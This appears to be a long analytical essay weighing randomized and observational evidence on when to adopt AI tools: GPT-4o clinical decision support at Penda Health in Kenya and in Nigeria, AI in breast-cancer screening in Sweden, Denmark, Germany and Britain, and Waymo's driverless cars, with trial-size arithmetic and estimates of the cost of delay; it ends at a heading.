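The most complete record of a modern AI tool comes from Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of its patients, often with no senior doctor to ask. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o language model to read clinicians' notes as they type. A green light means no concerns, a yellow one offers advice the clinician can ignore, and a red one opens a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

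NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy whose clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a murmur that turned out to come from a heart defect. Without the tool, she said, the boy would have gone home. If he had, probably nobody would have counted him as harmed by the lack of an alert.

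*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to about half the clinicians in each clinic, effectively at random. Then 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had it, checked the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. For every 18 visits with the tool, there was one fewer diagnostic error.

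These gains took work. An earlier version of the tool ran only when the clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made it automatic. In early testing, the automatic version gave red alerts for so many gaps in patients' histories that clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically to address them all, so Penda relaxed the threshold. In the first month of the study, clinicians who saw the red alerts left almost as many problems unfixed as those who didn't. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and the difference between the two groups grew.

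The result has two weaknesses. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians who did the rating, and took part in the analysis. The raters also judged care only from the notes. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make their care look better without changing it, much as the kidney alerts in Nanjing changed what doctors wrote in the discharge records. When Penda phoned the patients, 3.8% of the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could explain that difference, and fewer than four in ten patients answered.

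The next study started four days after the first ended and tracked what happened to the patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, half of whom had the tool. Research assistants who didn't know which group the patients were in phoned them after 3 and 14 days. A panel of Kenyan family physicians then decided whether the treatment had failed, meaning the patient had come back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a serious error or other harm.

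Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues found 23% lower odds of failure with the tool (plausible range 45% lower to 8% higher).

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions because the two groups of patients weren't spread evenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. The adjusted figure is better, and the estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. But because the result changes direction with the adjustment, it is weak evidence for or against the tool.

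The improvement in notes held up across 2,000 visits. When the clinician had the tool, the odds of a good rating from the panel were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. However, the tool made no clear difference to whether children with malnutrition got a diagnosis, or to how clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever and treated high blood pressure.

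The panel rated about 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The trial is also more independent than the first study. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI supplied computing credits but had no part in the design or analysis. However, two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

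### Why a modest benefit is hard to detect

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a great deal to expect from advice on a screen. Smaller effects need far more patients. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}{d^2}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average rate of the outcome in the two groups and $d$ is the difference between them. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Because $d$ is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients. Patients of the same clinician also tend to have similar results, so the Penda trial needed about 1.5 times as many, and the researchers allowed for losing 10% of them.

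Applying the rule with those allowances gives these rough totals:

| True effect of the tool | Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves treatment failures | 2.0% | 1.0% | 8,000 |
| Cuts them by a quarter | 2.0% | 1.5% | 37,000 |
| Cuts them by 15% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 108,000 |
| Cuts deaths and hospital stays by a third | 0.37% | 0.24% | 110,000 |

The 9,000 in the first row comes from the trial's own calculation. The second row uses the trial's best estimate of the real effect, five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The trial had about a quarter of the patients needed to detect an effect that small. Deaths and hospital stays matter most, but only 31 of the analysed patients had either. The researchers concluded that a trial of such rare events would need more than 100,000 patients, and one of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR it would need about 139,000.

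### A physician in the next room

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) addressed the other weakness of the first Penda study, that its raters never saw the patients. The study included 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, so nobody's treatment depended on the AI. Afterwards, the physician rated both plans without being told which was which.

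The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after using the tool, and after 95% of visits they said it had helped them give better care. But the physicians who had examined the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by only 2.5 percentage points, from 38%.

The results for laboratory tests were similar. After the feedback, health workers dropped 30 unnecessary malaria tests and one that would have been positive. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, which detected one case of each.

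Abaluck and colleagues also had academic physicians review the notes for 59 of the patients, chosen because the original plan was bad or had changed a lot. These reviewers strongly preferred the revised plans, and the share in which they found errors was about 16 percentage points lower. The physicians who had met these patients saw no clear improvement. The two groups disagreed mostly about patients with untreated high blood pressure. The reviewers valued the extra treatment the AI suggested, while the clinic's physicians may have doubted that those patients would keep it up. The reviewers had more training and may have been right, but the study is a good reason to doubt that fewer errors in the notes means healthier patients.

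The health workers were only slightly better than chance at picking out the AI's helpful suggestions. The AI made almost four suggestions per patient, and the health workers followed roughly a third of them. About half of all suggestions would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and about a third would have moved it further away. The health workers' difficulty in telling these apart matters for rules that rely on a clinician to catch the software's mistakes, including the FDA's January 2026 guidance.

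### Using a tool while testing it

The early results that held up were mostly about what clinicians do, such as giving antibiotics sooner or writing better notes. Early claims about patient outcomes have sometimes failed, as with the kidney alerts, and more often remain unsettled.

People who think institutions wait too long can make a strong case from Penda. It had about 52,000 relevant visits in the first study's 11 weeks, or roughly 240,000 a year. If the trial's best estimate is right, using the tool for every such visit would prevent about 1,200 treatment failures a year, with a plausible range from about 3,100 fewer failures to 240 more. The model costs about 4 cents a patient, or under $10,000 a year, and the tool seems to have saved more than that on antibiotics. Agweyu and colleagues add that Penda already audits its clinicians closely, so worse clinics might benefit more. On these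 numbers, a clinic like Penda that waited for proof would probably be making an error of omission, though most of the failures would be minor.

People who want proof before AI tools are adopted can point to Epic's first sepsis model. Mandatory outside testing would have revealed its weaknesses sooner. In Nigeria, the health workers' enthusiasm was almost no guide to whether patients would benefit. Hospitals that judge a tool by staff surveys or tidier records could easily buy one that doesn't help patients.

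Penda's rollout is a better model than buying a tool for every clinician or waiting. Penda switched the tool on for half its clinicians, so it reached many patients immediately and the other patients provided a comparison. This approach suits tools that are cheap, easy to switch off and subject to a clinician's judgement. It is much less suitable for a tool that acts by itself, because people may not notice its mistakes in time.

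A more conclusive trial would randomize clinicians in the same way but include far more patients and some poorer clinics. At the pace of the 2025 trial, enrolling 139,000 patients would take more than three years. If Penda could count every eligible visit by a patient who had signed its general consent form, as the first study did, enrollment would take about nine months, but the trial would need a better way than phone calls to learn patients' outcomes. Physicians could independently examine a sample of the patients, as they did in Kano.

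Large trials of sepsis alerts are possible. The SEPTIC trial has finished with 25,668 emergency patients, according to Veeva's *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients*, and Veeva's *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for inpatients* lists another 12,284 on the wards. SEPTIC randomly assigned patients to four groups to test alerts to nurses and alerts to prescribers, which should help show who ought to get the alerts.

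For a tool like AI Consult, the trial would also have to allow the software to change. GPT-4o is far weaker than the models available now, and Penda built its tool so that it could switch models. If the clinics upgraded partway through, the trial would measure the effect of giving clinicians an up-to-date assistant, which is closer to what a clinic would be buying than any single model.

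## Breast screening: what early and late adopters learned

Hospital alerts are hard to judge because their effect depends on how staff respond. Breast screening is simpler to judge because every woman has the same test, cancer registries later record who had the disease, and countries with similar programmes have made opposite choices about the same kind of software.

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes invite healthy women to have one every few years and recall some of them for further tests. In much of Europe two radiologists read each mammogram, a practice called double reading. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides. American clinics usually rely on one radiologist.

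Screening misses some cancers even when two readers check each mammogram. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, German screening found about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Most of the others were interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Programmes judge their readers by sensitivity, the share of cancers they find, and specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly clear.

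AI can help in several ways:

- It can replace one of the two readers. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, one radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.
- It can sort mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist reads the low-risk ones and two read the rest.
- It can act as a third reader and send a mammogram to the panel even when both radiologists saw nothing.
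- It can mark suspicious spots for a radiologist to check.

### The first computer aids

The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) software in 1998. In an influential early study, Freer and Ulissey (2001) had radiologists read 12,860 mammograms without the software's marks and then look again with them. The second look raised the number of cancers found by 19.5% and the share of women recalled from 6.5% to 7.7%. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, soon paid extra for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists used it on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

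The gain did not last. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, followed 222,135 women at 43 American facilities, seven of which started using CAD during the study. Specificity at those seven fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found rose only from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

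CAD's defenders could blame its poor results on old film mammograms or on radiologists who were still learning to use it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) therefore examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without CAD. Among radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it. By then CAD was costing Americans more than $400 million a year.

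The early study probably misled people because it compared each radiologist's first look with their own second look. A radiologist who knows a second look is coming may take less care over the first, which makes the second seem more useful than it is.

CAD did better as a substitute for a second reader. In an English trial of 31,057 women, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) found that one reader with CAD caught 198 of 227 cancers and two readers caught 199, though the single reader recalled slightly more women. The result suggests that the software's value depends on what it replaces, since it added no measurable benefit for American radiologists who were already reading alone.

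### The Swedish trial

MASAI, the largest completed randomised trial of modern AI in screening, enrolled 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, with the AI's marks to help them. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

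In a trial of AI-supported mammography screening, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less scan reading. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and take two years to count. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

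The researchers set out to show that AI wasn't much worse than two readers, and decided in advance to accept a rise in interval cancers of up to 20%. The result met that limit only narrowly. It is good evidence that AI can save a lot of work without much loss, but weaker evidence that it prevents interval cancers. The AI group did have fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), which are the ones most likely to kill.

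### Denmark and Germany adopted early

The Copenhagen area's screening programme did not wait for MASAI. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026) reports that Ilse Vejborg, who runs the programme, and colleagues first tested the software on past mammograms from 114,421 women. Used alone, at the same sensitivity as the radiologists, the AI would have raised nearly three times as many false alarms. If it had handled only the lowest-risk mammograms and recalled only the very highest-risk women, screening would have done about as well as with two radiologists and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. The programme bought and installed the software in three months and began using it in November 2021, with at least one radiologist still reading every mammogram.

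Over the first 13 months, the AI put 53,438 screenings in the low-risk group, and radiologists still found 14 cancers among them. All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram, which the radiologists had but the AI did not.

In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared 60,751 women screened before AI was introduced with 58,246 screened after. The share of women found to have cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, the share recalled fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, and the reading workload fell by a third. Nico Karssemeijer, one of the researchers, co-founded the company that makes the software.

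The groups in a before-and-after comparison can differ in more than the use of AI. The typical woman in the later group had gone 993 days since her last screening, against 845 in the earlier one, so cancers had about five more months to grow. When Vejborg compared women with similar gaps, screening with AI still found more cancers in all three ranges of gap length, but only one of the differences was too large for chance to explain easily. Recalls also fell, but only to about the 2.5% rate of the previous screening round, so either AI or the end of an unusually bad year could explain the fall.

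*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the results of the much larger German study, which covered 463,094 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled women at about the same rate. But the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the analysis could not fully correct for.

These results are all consistent with the Swedish trial, which makes another CAD-style disappointment unlikely. But Copenhagen had no control group, and in February 2026, more than four years after it started using the software, Vejborg still listed interval cancers as the next thing to find out about.

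### Britain waited

Britain made its decision at almost the same time as Copenhagen. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, had asked researchers at the University of Warwick to review the evidence. Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021) found no study that had measured AI's accuracy in screening practice. In the three large studies that tested AI on old mammograms, 34 of 36 systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists together. AI did far better in the small studies. The committee wanted better evidence before it would recommend AI.

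The evidence has changed since then. In a 2026 British study of about 175,000 women, screening with Google's AI found more cancers with fewer false alarms and, in one part of the study, cut reading time by almost a third, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) now tells women that the AI is as accurate as a human expert.

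The EDITH trial is meant to answer the committee. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registry entry, describes a study of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The trial randomly assigns one AI product to each centre and one of three reading methods to each clinic day. In the first, two people read every mammogram, as now. In the second, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI reads first, then one person reads the low-risk mammograms and two people read the others. The trial will count an AI method as better if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and as acceptable on recalls if it adds no more than two per 1,000. Two more recalls per 1,000 would mean about 4,000 more women called back each year across the whole programme.

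In February 2025 the organisers expected to start the trial that April, according to BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. The ethics committee approved it in November 2025, and recruitment started at the first centre, Cambridge, in November 2026, about 19 months late. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) says recruitment will take three years. The first results, on cancers found and women recalled, should therefore come around 2030, and results on interval cancers around 2033. The registry entry gives July 2029 as the study's end date, but it predates the latest delay.

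### What the wait may cost

If the NHS could have adopted AI in early 2026, when MASAI published its final results, but adopts it in 2030, it will have waited four years. Screening now prevents about 1,300 deaths a year in Britain, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026).

The high estimate assumes that the deaths prevented rise in proportion to sensitivity, which was 9% higher with AI in MASAI, and that every woman would have had AI from the first day. The low estimate counts only the extra cancers that would otherwise have surfaced between screenings, which were 0.21 per 1,000 women, or about 4% of the 5.0 per 1,000 that radiologists already found. It also assumes that a gradual rollout would have reached half the women on average.

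| | Low assumption | High assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths prevented a year, if every woman had AI | 55 | 118 |
| Share of women reached | 50% | 100% |
| Length of the wait | 4 years | 4 years |
| Deaths from waiting | about 110 | about 470 |

Most of these deaths would happen years later. The true figure could be zero or negative, since MASAI did not rule out a small rise in interval cancers. The trial itself reduces the loss slightly, because about 440,000 women will get AI while it runs.

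About 40% of the estimate comes from the late start. If EDITH had begun on time, the NHS would have its answer 19 months sooner, which might have prevented between 40 and 190 deaths on the same assumptions. Some of that time went on necessary preparation, but meanwhile no woman got AI through the trial and it produced no evidence. The delay is a better reason to criticise the British approach than the decision to run a trial.

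The more certain loss is readers' time. Two readers each check the mammograms of two million women a year, which makes four million readings. At one to three minutes per reading, cutting that number by between a third and 44% would free the equivalent of roughly 15 to 55 full-time doctors. That would help, but it is small compared with a shortage that the Royal College of Radiologists put at 30% in 2025. More recalls could also cancel out the saving. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that if the recall rate in Norway rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra work would outweigh what the programme saved by replacing one reader with AI.

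### Reasons not to hurry

The main worry is overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms. The woman may then have surgery and radiotherapy she didn't need. In MASAI, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. That fall accounts for only about one in seven of the extra cancers so far. Radiologists would have found some of the others at the next screening anyway, when they might have been harder to treat, and the rest might never have caused symptoms.

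Overdiagnosis also makes the high estimate too high, because every harmless cancer that AI finds raises its measured sensitivity without saving anyone.

Researchers disagree about how much overdiagnosis is occurring. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, interprets the Swedish gain as a real benefit, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The Danish figures are less reassuring because the share of cancers that were invasive fell from 84.9% to 79.6%, and a larger share were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct. A model in *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* estimates that 17% of ductal carcinomas in situ are overdiagnosed when women are screened every three years, as in Britain.

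Swedish results may also not carry over to Britain. A quarter of the women in MASAI were under 47, younger than Britain invites, and Sweden screens more often. The software changes too. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and Copenhagen has already moved to version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by Norwegian screening, against 87.1% for the older one. A programme that kept its old cut-off after such an update could unintentionally send a different set of women to a second reader.

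### What would settle it

Nobody has mortality data for AI screening, and a trial probably can't provide it. Even on the high assumption, one round of AI screening would prevent only about 13 deaths among 220,000 women, the number in each EDITH group, which is far too few to distinguish from chance.

Interval cancers are the next best measure, but trials that use them also need to be very large. By the rule of thumb for trial size, detecting a 12% fall at Swedish rates would take about 600,000 women per group, compared with 53,000 in MASAI. EDITH's three years between screenings help because more cancers have time to appear, but its results will probably need to be pooled with those of MASAI and other trials to give a firm answer.

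The next round of screening, three years later, may be more informative. If AI finds dangerous cancers early, radiologists should then find fewer cancers in the AI groups. If they find just as many, a lot of the extra cancers were probably harmless. EDITH is due to measure this.

The NHS could start using AI before then. If the 2030 results show no fewer cancers found and few extra recalls, it could extend AI to randomly chosen clinic days, much as Penda gave AI to randomly chosen clinicians, and go back to two readers if later results are bad. This would take longer than Copenhagen's three months, but the programme would learn whether the software was helping.

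## Driverless cars: estimating the deaths caused by waiting

Driverless cars have had no randomized trial, so the argument about how long to wait for them began with a model. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a nonprofit research institute, estimates how many people would die if governments held out for cars that drove much better than people. According to the paper, more than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and human error causes over 90% of crashes. A car that drove only slightly better than people could save many lives if enough people used it.

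### The RAND model

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compares three rules, under which a government would let people buy driverless cars once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

The model doesn't forecast anything by itself. As Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, the user has to supply the assumptions:

- how much people will drive, and whether driverless cars make them travel more
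- how much safer ordinary cars will become
- how quickly people will switch to driverless cars
- how safe the new cars are at first, how fast they improve, and whether owners can upgrade old ones

The model then estimates how many people die each year with and without driverless cars. Kalra and Groves ran it on 500 combinations of assumptions. In the long run, waiting for much safer cars never saved more lives than the 10% rule. At best the death tolls were about the same, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million extra deaths.

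RAND published two of the scenarios in detail:

| | Release at 10% safer | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer than people | 2035 | 2040 |
| Driverless cars cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles and had worked on Google's driverless car project. RAND disclosed this and said that neither the spouse nor the companies had influenced the work. Gifts and RAND's own income funded the work.

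### How fast cars improve without wide use

A much simpler calculation gives nearly the same totals, and makes it easier to see where the difference comes from:

$$\text{lives saved} = D \times \sum_t u_t\, s_t$$

Here $D$ is the number of people who would die on the roads each year without driverless cars, $u_t$ is the share of miles that driverless cars cover in year $t$, and $s_t$ is how much safer they are than human drivers that year. If $u$ and $s$ rise linearly between RAND's dates and $D$ is 53,000, early release saves about 1.1 million lives and late release about 570,000. The value of $D$ reflects the assumption in RAND's scenario that Americans drive more and more.

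The early cars' modest safety advantage hardly affects these totals, because few people own one at first. Between 2020 and 2035 they prevent only about 75,000 deaths. Nearly all of the benefit comes later, and it is larger with early release because people start switching 20 years sooner.

The result depends on how long developers would need to build a nearly perfect car using only small test fleets. RAND's scenario assumes 20 years. If they needed only six, the strict rule would lead to about as many deaths as allowing the cars earlier, since RAND assumes that people switch faster to a car that is already very safe. Each additional year of waiting would add about 38,000 deaths by 2070.

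Kalra and Groves thought progress that fast was implausible. The software learns from varied roads and weather, and in 2017 the test fleets were small and had a safety driver in every car. Groves said in Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017) that nearly perfect cars "may be extremely difficult to achieve without widespread deployment". If he is wrong, most of the half million deaths disappear from the estimate.

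### The Insurance Institute study

Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, but that year Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. It later added San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, published the best independent test of Waymo's safety in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared crashes per mile for Waymo's cars and human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024.

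Most of the work went into counting crashes fairly. Companies had to tell the federal government about almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They counted the "maybe" cases as reportable, which makes the driverless cars look slightly worse.

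Only 159 of the 736 crashes passed this test, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% lower, with a plausible range of 60% to 75%. Their rate of crashes that injured someone was 81% lower.

The cities differed a lot:

| | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
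|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% more |

The Austin figure comes from two crashes in about half a million miles, so we can learn almost nothing from it. The San Francisco comparison probably makes Waymo look worse than it was, because Waymo drove mostly in the crowded city itself, while the figure for human drivers also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas.

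Other parts of the method favour Waymo. Its cars didn't use freeways, and the study left freeways out of the human figures too. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody in them, so fewer people could be hurt. The empty cars can't explain the whole gap, because the study also found far fewer crashes of any kind.

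The figures for human drivers include those who were drunk or distracted. That is the right comparison for estimating how many lives the cars could save, though a sober, careful driver might do much better than the average.

### What the government doesn't collect

Teoh and colleagues complain that nobody can keep repeating this kind of study. The federal database had 1,692 records for 977 separate incidents, because companies and their contractors often reported the same crash several times. Companies had blacked out part or all of nearly every description. A 2025 rule change removed many trivial incidents, but researchers still have to read the rest one by one.

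The larger gap is mileage. No federal rule makes companies report how far their cars drive, and only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate, so outsiders can't tell whether other companies' cars are safer than human drivers. The 68% therefore applies to Waymo alone, and Teoh and colleagues warn that it may not hold in cities Waymo hasn't yet entered. They want every company to report its miles by month and place, and whether a human was supervising.

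IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

### What this does to the RAND estimate

Waymo's cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, about one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive, so they aren't yet in wide use. After only 50 million driverless miles, they had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo seems to have made its cars this safe before wide use, at least on city streets in good weather, which RAND had thought implausible.

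There is also little sign that the gap between driverless cars and human drivers widens as the cars drive more miles. A 2017 study by Teoh and Kidd found that Google's cars, which still had test drivers on board, crashed 64% less often than people. Waymo's driverless crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but chance could explain a change that size. Keeping the rate steady while removing test drivers and adding new cities is still an improvement, though crash rates don't measure it.

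This weakens the case for letting the public buy cars that are only 10% safer, since a company can apparently make its cars much safer than that first. But Waymo did so through a staged release, carrying paying passengers in one city and then another. A rule that kept driverless cars off all public roads until they were nearly perfect would have prevented that release too, and RAND's warning largely applies to such a rule.

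### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas up to June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off, and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone (three, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers).

Waymo produced these figures about its own product, but they are easy to check because it uses the crash reports it must file with the government and publishes the data behind the results. Academic journals have also published its method. Unlike the IIHS method, it raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. With those changes, human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the IIHS figure,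 and Waymo's advantage there becomes 90%. The true figures for San Francisco are probably somewhere between those of the two studies.

The airbag figure helps with the problem of empty cars, since an airbag goes off whether or not anyone is in the seat. It shows about the same advantage as the injury figure.

### Why 271 million miles can't settle the death rate

RAND's model estimates deaths, but most of this evidence is about crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven.

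Human drivers would have had only about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, which is too few for a precise comparison. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it thinks it hasn't driven far enough, but its count of serious crashes shows that at most three can have been fatal. If none was, its true rate of fatal crashes is probably at least 38% below the human rate. If three were, its rate could be anywhere from 90% lower to nearly 50% higher. The estimate of six may also be too high, because people probably have fewer fatal crashes on slow city streets than on the faster roads in the IIHS data.

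Over a billion miles, human drivers would have about 22 fatal crashes. If Waymo had four, its true rate would probably be between 54% and 95% lower than theirs, which is precise enough for most decisions. At the present pace, Waymo would need three to four more years to reach a billion miles, though its software will have changed many times by then.

A 10% improvement is far harder to prove. The human rate is already well known, so only the driverless cars need measuring, which halves the mileage given by the usual rule of thumb for trial size. The trial would still need about 36 billion miles, or more than 150 years of driving at Waymo's pace. A regulator who adopted RAND's lenient rule and insisted on proof from deaths would effectively never approve a car. Regulators would have to rely on injuries and airbag deployments instead, and assume that deaths fall too. Kalra conceded in 2017 that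 there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

### Places that have said no

New York has moved away from robotaxis. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City, then withdrew the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support (Insurance Journal, 2026, *New York Governor Hochul Pulls Robotaxi Expansion Proposal*). The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 drivers, had opposed the plan because it could destroy jobs (Transport Topics, *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*). In the city, officials let a pilot of eight Waymo cars expire on 31 March (Zipper, 2026, *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*).

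Concern about jobs also stopped Massachusetts from legalising driverless taxis. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, reports that the governor's office dropped the provision after meeting labour leaders, including those of a union of 70,000 app drivers.

Some Minneapolis council members wanted a human monitor in the driver's seat of every driverless taxi, citing safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers (MPR News, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026). The mayor vetoed the rule, and in October the council failed to override the veto. In September, after months of headlines about robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews, San Diego's council called for more safeguards and local control over the cars (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards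 surrounding robotaxis*, 2026).

The safety data leave out delays to emergency crews. If a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, neither IIHS nor Waymo would count the death, because there was no crash. Fire and ambulance services would have to log these delays before anyone could weigh them against the crashes the cars prevent.

Job losses are real too, but no estimate of lives saved includes them. A state may reasonably decide to protect 20,000 incomes, but it should say what it expects to give up in return, which at present isn't much. Waymo's service averages about 42 million miles a year in each of its five areas, and human drivers would have about one fatal crash over that distance. A city that delays a service of that size for a year therefore loses the chance to prevent about one fatal crash and, by Waymo's estimate, about nine crashes with serious injuries.

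Even that estimate may be too high. Waymo planned to expand to 20 more cities in 2026, so cars that can't go to Boston may go to Dallas and prevent crashes there instead. In New York City, many passengers would otherwise take the subway, and a robotaxi that replaces a subway trip adds a car to the road without removing a human driver.

RAND's large estimates would apply only if delays like these postponed the day when most cars are driverless. If every state waited one extra year and people switched to driverless cars a year later as a result, the simple calculation gives about 38,000 more deaths by 2070. A single state's delay would probably account for little of that, unless other states copied it.

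### One bad crash

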